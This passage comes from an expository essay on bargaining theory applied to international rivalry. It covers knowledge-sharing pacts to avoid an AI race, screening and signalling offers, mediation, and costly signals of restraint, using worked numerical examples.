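Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and both go back to pursuing their own interests, which may mean racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

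Suppose the leader pays the laggard in money to stay out of the race. The leader moves further ahead with every discovery. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not resume racing even without the money, and the leader will then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would do better to start racing again just before it falls that far behind. But then the leader has no reason to pay in the period before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the deal never begins. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and carry on racing.

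Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard as close behind the leader as it was at the start. The laggard therefore keeps its threat, and the leader always has a reason to keep its side of the deal. The declining side in the illustration lacks this protection.

In Stafford and Trager's model, sometimes only money works. For example, when discoveries are rare, payments can last so long that the laggard does not mind that they will eventually end. Knowledge has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. If transformative AI is close, the pact will not last long, so the laggard has less to gain from it.

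The leader could also let the laggard use its AI systems without explaining how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote but do not analyse it. By their reasoning, it should have the same weakness as money, because the laggard would enjoy the benefits while falling further behind in its ability to build such systems. Hosted computing power may be somewhat better, since the laggard's researchers could use it to develop their own skills and models. But the more it helps them do this, the less restraint the leader gets in return.

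### How large the gap can be

When ordinary discoveries are worth little in the model, a race is easiest to avoid if one side is far ahead, because a distant laggard gives up by itself. The same can be true when accidents are very harmful, since the leader may share knowledge just to stop the laggard from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the laggard will do research however far behind it is, and a leader with a big advantage has little reason to compensate it for stopping. A pact may then be possible only if the gap is moderate.

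In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being decisive. The pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, its chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share.

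Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. In the same example, losing the race lowers a competitor's payoff four times as much per period as doing research does. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from defeat to match the loss from research, no gap between leader and laggard allows a pact. The laggard would accept a pact however large the gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to give anything away. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no pact is possible whatever the stakes.

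Real governments cannot count discoveries in this way, and each side may think it is closer to winning than it is. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or reveal particular milestones on a schedule. Either method would be easier to put in a treaty than a gap of two discoveries, but the parties still would not know whether the gap was the right size.

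A leader also has a safety reason not to let its rival catch up completely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that when two rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### When one side cannot monitor the other

Either state might cheat. The laggard could continue its research in secret while accepting the leader's knowledge, and the leader could hide its discoveries instead of sharing them. Stafford and Trager study these problems separately.

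A laggard that does research in secret cannot use its new discoveries openly without revealing the research, so it gets no immediate benefit from them. An accident would also expose it. Its only reason to cheat is the chance of reaching transformative AI first. For some values in the model, that chance is tempting enough that the leader expects cheating and no pact is made. But if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better by complying, even without monitoring.

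If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, it cannot demand one piece of knowledge for each of them. The leader instead hands over one piece at regular intervals. If the leader happens to make no discoveries for a long time, the gap may close, and the leader will have nothing left to share when the next delivery is due. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so it abandons the arrangement and goes back to racing. Such a pact can still work if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable and each has only a small chance of being decisive.

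These results show that a pact doesn't always need perfect monitoring. They are less reassuring for two equally secretive states, because they all involve one side that can see what the other is doing.

### If the laggard could attack

The states in Stafford and Trager's model can race or stop racing, but they cannot go to war. This matters because the pact ends with the leader reaching transformative AI and keeping the last discovery for itself. If that discovery also brings military dominance, the laggard faces the same kind of power shift as the declining side in the illustration, only later. The laggard also cannot plan to attack at the last safe moment, because nobody knows which discovery will be decisive, so in every period it would have to weigh the knowledge it still expects to receive against the risk that this is its last chance to attack.

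The receiver keeps shared knowledge after attacking, so peace requires the stricter condition from the illustration, that (a − 2b)t be at least 0.3. No amount of knowledge can satisfy this unless a is more than twice b. Knowledge that takes years to turn into military strength, such as how to train engineers or build chip factories, might meet this condition. A ready-made tool for breaking into computer networks would not, because the receiver could use it at once.

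### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that would simply stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade, objected to giving up something that the superpowers would keep. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final treaty commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

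This resembles the pact in the model, since countries that were fairly close to a dangerous technology gave it up and received help with a related one. But the historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, doubts that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries that did not join.

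The evidence on whether the help encouraged restraint is also mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager review suggest that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, as one would expect if the knowledge has military uses. One of these studies also finds that states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme, but that may be partly because states with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to join.

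Knowledge about safety may be easier to share, because the giver benefits when its rival has fewer accidents. Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even in the fiercest periods of the Cold War. But states with more experience have not always shared what they know. When a technology is complex, scientists from both sides have to work closely together to pass on practical skills, which makes it harder to avoid revealing secrets.

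## Setting the size of an offer when the rival's strength is hidden

In the two-period illustration, the rising side could calculate the 0.3 it had to pay because it knew exactly what the declining side expected from war. Real governments have to name a sum without this knowledge. Asking the rival won't help, since one that expects little from war will claim to expect a lot. An offer large enough for the strongest possible rival overpays all the weaker ones, while a smaller offer risks war with a strong one.

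In what economists call screening, the uninformed side makes an offer that some types of rival accept and others refuse. A type is one possibility for what the rival privately knows about its own strength or costs. The proposer here has no private information. If it did, the rival could also draw conclusions from the size of the offer.

### The best offer

Kennard and colleagues work out the best offer for a proposer that makes a single offer, which the receiver either accepts or rejects by going to war. The receiver accepts any offer worth at least its war payoff. Choosing an offer therefore means choosing a marginal type, the accepting receiver with the highest war payoff.

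Let w be the marginal type's war payoff, S the total value of peace to both sides, and W the proposer's own war payoff. F(w) is the chance that the receiver's war payoff is w or less, and f(w) is the density of types at w. The proposer expects

F(w)(S − w) + (1 − F(w))W

Suppose it raises its offer slightly. It pays more to every type that would have accepted anyway, at a cost of F(w) per unit. It also wins over new types at a rate of f(w) per unit, and gains S − w − W from each. At the best offer these effects balance:

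F(w)/f(w) = S − w − W

The right-hand side is what the proposer and the marginal type together save by making peace. It is positive at the best offer, so the proposer stops raising its offer while peace with slightly stronger types would still benefit both sides. Kennard and colleagues compare this to monopoly pricing. A monopolist loses some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make, because it would have to cut the price for everyone to win them.

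The analysis of the best offer assumes that the proposer can pay any amount and that its own war payoff does not depend on the receiver's type. It also assumes a well-behaved distribution of types, such as the normal distribution, so that there is only one best offer, and that both sides must keep any deal they accept.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength

The examples below use a prize worth 1 and a receiver whose war payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The best offer depends on why the proposer is unsure of this payoff.

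Suppose that only the receiver's cost of war is hidden. Everyone knows that the receiver has a 60 percent chance of winning, but its cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so its war payoff lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The proposer has a 40 percent chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, so its war payoff is 0.3. If all payoffs in the receiver's range are equally likely, F(w)/f(w) equals w − 0.2. The condition becomes w − 0.2 = 1 − w − 0.3, which gives a best offer of 0.45. Receivers with a war payoff above 0.45 refuse, so war follows 37.5 percent of the time.

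All of these wars are wasteful, because the proposer could give even the most demanding receiver 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it gets from fighting. But it can't tell which receivers are the most demanding, so it would have to offer 0.6 to all of them. It expects more, about 0.46, from making a lower offer and risking war.

Now suppose that both sides' costs are known but the receiver's chance of winning is hidden. The proposer's own war payoff is also uncertain, because a receiver that is more likely to win makes the proposer more likely to lose. If C is the two sides' combined cost of war, fighting a receiver with war payoff w leaves the proposer with 1 − w − C. Peace therefore saves C with every type, and the balancing condition becomes w − 0.2 = C, so the best offer is 0.2 + C. If the combined cost is 0.1, the proposer offers 0.3 and war follows 75 percent of the time.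 If it is 0.3, the offer rises to 0.5 and the chance of war falls to 25 percent. Once the cost reaches 0.4, the proposer offers 0.6 and every type accepts.

Hidden strength does not always make a single offer riskier than hidden costs do. With strength hidden and a combined cost of 0.3, war wastes as much on average as in the hidden-cost illustration, but its probability is 25 percent instead of 37.5 percent. When costs are hidden, the receivers that demand the most are those with the lowest costs of war. Peace with them saves the least, so the proposer has the least reason to buy them off.

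In the two-period illustration, hidden strength can raise the payment needed to secure peace without causing a war. Suppose the declining side's present chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, instead of exactly 80. The payment it requires is then between 0.1 and 0.5. War would cost the two sides 0.6 in total, which is more than the width of this range, so the rising side does best to pay 0.5, which guarantees peace. But if war cost each side only 0.1, the best payment would be 0.3, and the declining side would refuse it half the time. The cost of war therefore determines whether the rising side is willing to pay enough to guarantee peace, whereas with full information the necessary payment was 0.3 at either cost.

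### When allowing payments makes war more likely

Kennard and colleagues also compare bargaining with side payments to bargaining over policy alone. Payments often make a deal more likely, because the proposer can choose the policy that creates the most total value and settle the rest in money. But they can also make a deal less likely.

In an invented example, a proposer would lose 5 in a war, and the receiver's war payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. The proposer can open its market to the receiver's exports. Opening it fully would cost the proposer 3, and each unit of cost is worth 2 to the receiver. If money cannot change hands, the proposer opens its market at a cost of 2.5. This gives the receiver 5, so even the most demanding type accepts. A smaller concession isn't worth the risk, since giving the receiver 1 less would save the proposer only 0.5 and create a 20 percent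 chance of war.

If the receiver can pay for access, the proposer opens its market fully, which is worth 6 to the receiver, and charges 2. Receivers with a war payoff above 4 refuse, and war follows 20 percent of the time. The proposer still prefers this because its expected loss falls from 2.5 to 1.8. It now offers the receiver less net value because each unit it withholds saves it a full unit instead of half a unit.

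The general condition compares what the proposer gains from peace with the marginal type when payments are possible and when they are not. Payments raise the risk of war if

(gain with payments) / (gain without payments) < v′/c′

Here v′ is the value to the receiver of a slightly larger concession and c′ is the proposer's loss from it, both measured at the policy the proposer would offer without payments. In the example, the gains are 4 and 2.5, so their ratio is 1.6, which is less than 2.

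The condition implies that payments can raise the risk of war only when v′ is greater than c′ and the rival pays the proposer for a concession that the proposer can make while giving up relatively little. In this model, letting a proposer pay its rival for peace never makes war more likely. The finding therefore gives much more reason for caution about selling concessions to a rival than about paying for its restraint.

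Payments can also help a proposer find out what its rival wants. Kennard and colleagues consider a receiver whose war payoff is known but which may place a high or low value on a concession. The proposer can offer a large concession at a high price and a smaller one at a lower price. It makes the smaller concession less attractive so that a receiver with a high value does not choose it. Each type then picks the package meant for it, and there is no war. However, a proposer that expects enough from war will offer only the expensive package, and a receiver with a low value will fight.

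A menu like this cannot separate strong receivers from weak ones, because they all prefer whichever package is worth most. Their preferences differ only over the risk of war, which strong receivers mind less. Any procedure that gives strong receivers a better deal therefore has to use that risk.

### What other procedures could achieve

Instead of relying on a single offer, rivals could make counteroffers, exchange messages or submit to arbitration. The revelation principle lets economists study all these procedures at once. Any outcome that a bargaining procedure produces can also be reached through a simpler one, in which each side privately reports its type and has no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this simpler kind can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can.

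In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite applied this method to the sale of a single object. The buyer and seller each know only their own value for the object, and the two values are independent. Both are risk-neutral, either can decline to take part, and no outsider contributes money. If the ranges of possible values overlap, so that trade might or might not be worthwhile, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. Each side must receive enough to make honesty worthwhile, and these rewards add up to more than the trade yields.

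The loss can be large. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, trade would be worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible procedure, it happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, which is about 28 percent of the time. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade possible with a subsidy of one sixth, but that equals the average gain from trade.

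The theorem could apply to a payment for giving up a weapons programme, if the programme might be worth more to its owner than its removal is worth to the rival. Adding a second asset to the negotiation sometimes makes efficient trade possible. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, show that this can happen when each party owns one of two assets that are worth more together, such as a port and the railway that serves it. Each party is then eager to buy the other's asset as well as reluctant to sell its own. If one party owns both, efficient trade is impossible. The pattern is reversed for assets that can replace each other.

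War is different from trade because fighting always wastes something, so both sides know that some deal would be better. Fey and Ramsay start from this point in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. They assume that the sides' private information is independent and that agreements are voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement after seeing it and drawing conclusions from it.

If only the costs of fighting are hidden, an arbitrator can always guarantee peace by dividing the prize according to each side's known chance of winning. Neither side can then gain by fighting, whatever its cost. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this kind of uncertainty with Britain in the 1930s, when the Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go.

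Peace can be guaranteed only if all types of a state expect the same settlement. If tougher types got more, the others would imitate them. Fey and Ramsay prove that a more resolved state can do better than a less resolved one only if there is some chance of war.

Hidden strength is a harder problem. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well it would handle a surprise attack on two fronts. The most confident types on both sides may then together expect more than there is to share. If each would expect a 70 percent chance of winning, with the disputed prize worth 1, their claims add up to 1.4. No procedure can then guarantee peace unless the combined cost of war is at least 0.4, which brings the claims down to 1.

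In the illustrations with a prize of 1, only the receiver has private information. When its strength is hidden, the critical combined cost is 0.2, half the width of the receiver's range of war payoffs.

| Illustration | Best single offer | Chance of war | Can another procedure guarantee peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost, proposer's war payoff 0.3 | 0.45 | 37.5% | Yes, by giving the receiver between 0.6 and 0.7 |
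| Hidden strength, combined cost 0.1 | 0.30 | 75% | Only if an outsider adds at least 0.1 |
| Hidden strength, combined cost 0.3 | 0.50 | 25% | Yes, by giving the receiver between 0.6 and 0.7 |

In the bottom row, the proposer accepts a 25 percent risk of war for a very small gain. It expects about 0.41 from its best single offer and would have 0.4 for certain if it gave the receiver 0.6. A government that is at all unsure of its estimates would probably do better to make the larger offer. In the middle row, making an offer certain to be accepted would mean giving up much more, since the proposer expects about 0.51 from its best offer and 0.5 even from going straight to war. An outside power could make up the difference, but Fey and Ramsay note that when the costs of war are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

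### What a mediator adds

Even when no procedure can guarantee peace, a mediator may make war less likely. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two rivals that are each either strong or weak. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1. A strong side always beats a weak one and takes the remaining 0.8, while evenly matched sides expect 0.4 each. Each side has a two-thirds chance of being strong. A strong side then expects about 0.53 from war, which is more than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split, so it won't agree to that split in advance.

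By the formulas of Hörner and colleagues, the mediator should ask each side in private how strong it is and then act as follows:

- If both report that they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If only one reports that it is strong, it proposes 0.8 for that side five times out of six, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, it proposes an equal split one time in four. Otherwise it walks out and they fight.

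War then happens a third of the time. The walkouts deter weak sides from claiming to be strong, because the claim may lead to a war they are sure to lose.

If the two sides announce their strength directly to each other instead, the best outcome with honest announcements has a 40 percent chance of war. A strong side that knows its rival is weak will insist on 0.8. The mediator can sometimes get it to accept half, because a strong side offered half thinks there is a three-in-four chance that its rival is strong too. Admitting weakness to the mediator therefore hurts a side less than admitting it to the rival, so a lower chance of war is enough to discourage lying.

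An arbitrator who could enforce decisions could not reduce the risk of war any further than the mediator does. The arbitrator would give a strong side 0.75 against a weak one every time, which is what the strong side gets on average from the mediator. This is encouraging for international disputes, where no such arbitrator exists.

But the model requires an unusual mediator, one with no stake in the outcome, no information of its own and no money to contribute. It must also be able to commit to walking out when both sides claim to be strong, even though a deal would still be better for everyone. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator that cannot do this may do no better than direct talks. They argue that their assumptions fit many real cases because single states, which often have their own interests and money, are less than a third of the mediators in crises. Mediation also helps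 because the hidden information concerns strength. In other work, Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator who meets the sides separately has no advantage over direct talks when only costs are hidden.

All these models fix the losses from war in advance. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace*, Zheng (2019) lets them depend on how hard each side fights. The side that makes the greater effort wins, but both bear the burden of their own efforts, which is lighter for a stronger side. A neutral mediator proposes a split, which either side can refuse. Whether a side gains by refusing depends on what its rival then infers about its strength. A rival that thinks it faces the strongest possible opponent will fight hard. But if it thinks its opponent is weak, it will make little effort, and a strong opponent can win without fighting hard.

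Zheng therefore separates two standards. Peace is implementable if there is a split that both sides accept, given some shared expectation of what would follow a refusal. It is securable if they accept the split whatever they expect. When both sides' strengths are evenly spread over the same range, peace is always implementable, but it is securable only if the weakest type is at least half as strong as the strongest. If strengths run from 2 to 3, even a side that hopes its rival will badly underestimate it can expect no more than a third of the prize from fighting, so it accepts half. If they run from 1 to 4, it can hope for three quarters, and the mediator cannot be sure it will agree.

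Without a neutral mediator, a side that tries to buy peace cannot get even this limited security. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) studies the same kind of contest, but one rival offers the other a payment to withdraw. A payment can implement peace under some conditions but can never secure it, because the proposer keeps whatever it does not pay and so is always tempted to offer less.

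## What an offer, a demand or a display of arms reveals

When the side with private information moves first, its rival can try to infer from the move what kind of state it faces. Economists call this signalling. An offer of payment from that side makes peace more attractive to the receiver, and it may also change what the receiver expects peace to bring.

### A generous offer and a large power shift

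In the two-period illustration, both sides knew that the declining side's chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose that only the rising side knows how far that chance will fall. It could drop to 0.3 (a large shift) or only to 0.7 (a small one), and the declining side thinks the two are equally likely. Everything else is as before, with two prizes worth 1 each, war costs of 0.3 for each side, and the rising side making the offers. Once the shift has happened, both sides can see how large it was.

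After a large shift, the declining side expects 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 from war, so it gets none of the second prize. After a small shift it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the rising side has to concede that much. War in the first period is still worth 1.3 to the declining side. If it knew the truth, it would therefore want 1.3 now before a large shift but only 0.9 before a small one. (These sums include the first prize. Giving 1.3 means giving up the whole prize and adding a side payment of 0.3, while 0.9 is nine tenths of the prize and no side payment.)

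In a pooling outcome, both types of rising side make the same offer, so the declining side can't tell from the offer which type it faces. It expects to get 0.2 on average in the second period, so a payment of 1.1 now is enough to prevent war. The large-shift type keeps 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. The small-shift type must also concede 0.4 later, so it keeps 0.5. The small-shift type pays 0.2 more than it would if the declining side knew its type, and the large-shift type pays 0.2 less.

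In a separating outcome, each type makes a different offer and so reveals which type it is. The large-shift type offers 1.3, keeps 0.7 and avoids war. The small-shift type offers 0.9. But if an offer of 0.9 always prevented war, the large-shift type would offer 0.9 too and keep 1.1. The offer of 0.9 must therefore carry a risk of war, which is the only available way to discourage the large-shift type from making it.

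Let r be the chance that the declining side attacks after an offer of 0.9. War leaves either type of rising side with 0.1, so a large-shift type that offered 0.9 would expect

(1 − r) × 1.1 + r × 0.1 = 1.1 − r

It has no reason to imitate if this is at most 0.7, which means that r must be at least 0.4. The declining side is willing to attack 40 percent of the time because 0.9 now and 0.4 later are worth exactly as much to it as war. The small-shift type then expects 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. It would keep only 0.3 if it gave 1.3, so it prefers to take the risk. (No government needs to toss a coin for this to work. The rising side only has to be unsure what its rival's leaders will decide.)

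| Outcome in the illustration | Large-shift type gives now | Large-shift type expects | Small-shift type gives now | Small-shift type expects | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Separating | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Credible inspection before the offer | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |

In the separating outcome, a generous offer is evidence of a large coming shift, because the large-shift type has the most to lose from war and so will offer the most to avoid it. A generous offer can therefore lead to an attack. A declining side that thought both shifts equally likely would accept 1.2, since it would expect 1.4 in total. If it took the same offer as proof of a large shift, it would expect nothing more later and would attack to get 1.3 instead. The separating outcome is also perverse because all its wars are with the small-shift type,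 which the declining side has less reason to fear.

Pooling looks better, but it depends on how the declining side would interpret an unexpectedly low offer. If it took an offer of 1.0 as a sign of a large shift, it would attack, so neither type would try it. That interpretation is hard to defend, because the small-shift type is more willing to take the chance. Both types would gain 0.1 if the declining side accepted, but if it refused, the large-shift type would lose 0.8 and the small-shift type only 0.4. A declining side that works this out will take a lower offer as a sign of a small shift and accept it, so pooling breaks down.

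The small-shift type may also prefer to separate. If the declining side thinks a large shift is more than 60 percent likely, the pooled offer must be so large that the small-shift type would rather offer 0.9 and accept a 40 percent risk of war.

Credible inspection would remove the need for this risk. The small-shift type could prove that the shift will be small, give 0.9 and keep 0.7, which is 0.2 more than it gets from pooling. The large-shift type would lose the 0.2 it gains under pooling from its rival's ignorance. Refusing inspection would not protect this gain. If inspection had no drawbacks, the small-shift type would always invite it, so a refusal would reveal that the shift was going to be large. In practice, a state may have other reasons to refuse, such as military secrets unrelated to the shift. Compared with the separating outcome, inspection would not reduce the large-shift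 type's payoff and would raise the small-shift type's by 0.24.

### Arming in order to be paid

A state that wants a payment may build weapons to show that it would fight if it were not paid. In the model that Baliga and Sjöström adapt from a 1985 paper by Brito and Intriligator, this buildup can lead to war when the rivals do not know everything about each other.

A rich country, South, and a poor one, North, each divide their resources between guns and butter. South sees North's guns and offers some butter, and North either accepts the offer or goes to war. A country's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns, and the winner takes all the butter. War would cost South so much that it never wants to attack, but South does not know what war would cost North. A tough North has a low cost and will fight unless South offers it enough butter, while a weak North has such a high cost that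 it will never fight. Both types fight equally well with the same weapons and differ only in their willingness to fight.

South cannot reliably tell from North's weapons whether North is tough or weak. If only a tough North armed, South would pay whenever it saw weapons, and a weak North would then arm too. Baliga and Sjöström find exceptions only for a few exact combinations of values. If North is very likely to be tough, South pays and there is no war. War becomes possible when South thinks North is probably weak.

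Suppose, to put invented numbers into their formulas, that South has 15 units of resources and North has 1. War would cost South 3 and a tough North 1, and there is a 20 percent chance that North is tough. The outcome is then as follows:

- A tough North always spends its one unit on guns. A weak North does so half the time and otherwise makes butter.
- South makes 3 units of guns and 12 of butter. When it sees that North has armed, it pays 2 units half the time and nothing otherwise.
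- If South refuses to pay, a weak North backs down and a tough one attacks. War breaks out 10 percent of the time.

A weak North that bluffs gives up 1 unit of butter for an even chance that South will pay it 2, so on average it neither gains nor loses. When South sees guns, it thinks there is a one in three chance that North is tough. Paying would leave South with 10. Refusing would leave it with 12 if North is bluffing. If North is tough, refusing leads to a war that South has a 75 percent chance of winning, and South expects 0.75 × 12 − 3 = 6. Refusing therefore also gives South 10 on average. South could not keep to a more predictable policy. If it always paid, for example, every weak North would arm, and an armed North would be so unlikely to be tough that South would do better to stop paying.

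War becomes more likely as South grows richer. With 24 units instead of 15, South would have to pay a tough North 3 units. Bluffing would be more tempting, so South could pay only a third of the time without attracting too many bluffers, and the chance of war would rise to about 13 percent.

A weak North would have no use for guns if South never paid. Paying armed rivals therefore gives countries that would never fight a reason to arm, and their arming makes South less willing to pay a country that would fight. In Brito and Intriligator's original version, South can commit in advance to a policy for screening North. Baliga and Sjöström let South respond freely to what it sees, and say the main insights are the same.

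Going to war is also a signal, because only a tough North attacks in this model. Once South learns from the attack that North is tough, both sides would do better to stop fighting and agree on the payment that South has just refused. But if a short war were enough to win the payment, a weak North might start one too. South would like to discourage this by promising a long war, but it would be tempted to break that promise once fighting began. If only North's cost of fighting is hidden, the war should in theory end quickly, with large payments to both types. Real wars often last much longer. Baliga and Sjöström show that this can happen when North instead hides how long it can fight, because South can then find out only by fighting.

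### A strong side that asks for little

A strong country sometimes wants to hide its strength. In the autumn of 1950, as American-led UN forces advanced into North Korea, China threatened to intervene but made few visible preparations for war. American leaders concluded that the threat was not serious. In late November, their commanders estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops faced over 440,000 UN troops. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and they broke the UN offensive. By hiding its troops, China gained an advantage in battle but lost the chance to deter the Americans.

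Slantchev (2010) offers an explanation in *Feigning Weakness*. In his model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of a disputed prize. Its rival either accepts or goes to war, and can pay to mobilise extra forces before fighting. Mobilising is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong side therefore wants to appear strong during bargaining but weak if they go to war.

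To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 1 and the side making the demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side wins 80 percent of the time against an unprepared rival and 55 percent against a prepared one. For a weak side, the figures are 20 and 15 percent. War costs the side making the demand 0.1 and its rival 0.05, and mobilising costs the rival another 0.1. One outcome that fits Slantchev's conditions is:

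| | Demand of 0.4 | Demand of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a weak side | Always | Never |
| Made by a strong side | One time in three | Two times in three |
| Rival goes to war | One time in three | Four times in five |
| Rival mobilises first | No | Yes |

A strong side expects 0.5 from either demand. If its rival accepts the smaller one, the strong side gets 0.4, less than the 0.45 it would expect from fighting even a prepared rival. It makes the smaller demand only because the rival might refuse and go to war unprepared. With other numbers, the rival always accepts the smaller demand, and the strong side makes it because the larger one is too risky.

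Slantchev finds that such feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. A rival with more to fear from surprise will mobilise on weaker evidence, so the strong side has to be more careful not to arouse suspicion. If the strong side won 85 rather than 80 percent of the time against an unprepared rival, it would make the small demand only a quarter of the time.

A government that receives a modest demand for payment therefore can't assume that refusing is safe. It also can't conclude that a rival is weak just because no preparations are visible. Slantchev suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises because they find it harder to hide their resolve. His account of Korea depends on China having preferred deterrence to war. Some scholars think China wanted to fight, and if they are right, its secrecy needs no special explanation.

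### Offering a payment and asking for one

In the 2026 version of their paper on side payments, Lu and colleagues compare what happens when the first mover offers a payment with what happens when it asks for one. If the proposal fails, the two sides enter an all-pay contest like the one in Zheng's model, where neither can recover the effort it puts in, whoever wins. The hidden variable is how much each side values the prize. A side that values it more will fight harder, but the model includes no hidden weapons and no coming shift in power, so its results apply to preventive war only by analogy.

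When the proposer offers a payment, the receiver can take it and withdraw, which leaves the proposer with the prize. When the proposer asks for a payment, it promises to withdraw in return. In both cases the proposer makes a single proposal, and the two sides do not haggle.

Zheng's two standards apply here as well: peace is implementable if a deal holds under some beliefs, and secure if it holds under all of them. (The response to an unexpected proposal must still make sense given the receiver's beliefs. Otherwise one could always imagine a receiver foolish enough to accept almost nothing.)

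Suppose the proposer values the prize at between 1 and 2 and the receiver at between 2 and 2.4, with all values in each range equally likely. By the formulas of Lu and colleagues, any offer between about 0.76 and 1 can implement peace, but none can secure it, because there are two temptations to guard against and no single offer deals with both.

The receiver might refuse an offer in the hope of an easy fight. A receiver that values the prize at 2.4 does best if the proposer mistakes it for one that values the prize at only 2 and so makes too little effort. The receiver can then expect to gain about 0.83 from the contest, so a secure offer must be at least that large.

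The proposer, however, could gain by offering less and pretending to be more determined than it is. Suppose it offers 0.5 and the receiver concludes that the proposer is the most determined type, one that values the prize at 2. To be sure of winning, the receiver would have to make an effort that lowers its payoff by 2. It can therefore expect at most 0.4 from fighting, so it accepts the 0.5.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.4 exists because the receiver is unsure how much the proposer values the prize. Lu and colleagues prove that a gap remains whenever the receiver is at all unsure of this, so an offered payment can never make peace secure.

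When peace is not certain, the offers can resemble those in the separating outcome of the two-period illustration. Proposers that value the prize highly make an offer that the receiver always accepts, and the rest make a lower offer that the receiver sometimes refuses. Lu and colleagues find that outcomes with a limited number of different offers never have more than two. If every type made its own offer, each would do better to copy a type that valued the prize slightly less, because it would pay less if the receiver accepted and face a less determined opponent if the receiver refused.

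Asking for a payment can secure peace. Every type of proposer receives the same sum, and none wants to ask for less. The sum has to equal the lowest value the payer might place on the prize, because the proposer could safely raise a smaller request and a larger one would lead some payers to fight. For example, if the proposer's value is between 2.2 and 3 and the payer's is between 2 and 2.5, with all values again equally likely, a request for 2 secures peace.

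This security is fragile, because a government would have to know the lower limit of its rival's possible values and ask for exactly that amount. The deal also leaves a payer at the lower limit with nothing, and it fails if the proposer's possible values are spread too widely. A very determined proposer could then ask for too much on purpose, to provoke a refusal and fight an unprepared opponent, as Slantchev's strong side sometimes does. If its rival mistook it for a half-hearted proposer and made little effort, it could win the contest with little effort of its own.

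### Signals of good intentions

A declining state may worry less about how strong the other side will become than about what it will do with that strength. Patell and Guest model this problem for a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leading state can send a costly signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leading state gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it to threaten the rival's survival.

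They consider four kinds of cost:

- The state pays a sunk cost now, whatever it does later.
- It pays an instalment cost later, whatever it does.
- If it ties its hands, it pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- It pays a reducible cost now but recovers it by keeping its promise.

Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can show that a state is restrained. Suppose war would cost the leading state 10, and dominance would be worth 50 to it if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. A restrained state would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained state is willing to send.

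A side payment that a rising state makes today is a sunk cost in this sense. It can compensate the declining state for its coming losses, but it does not prove good intentions. Similarly, in the two-period illustration, the type with the most to gain from peace was also willing to pay the most for it.

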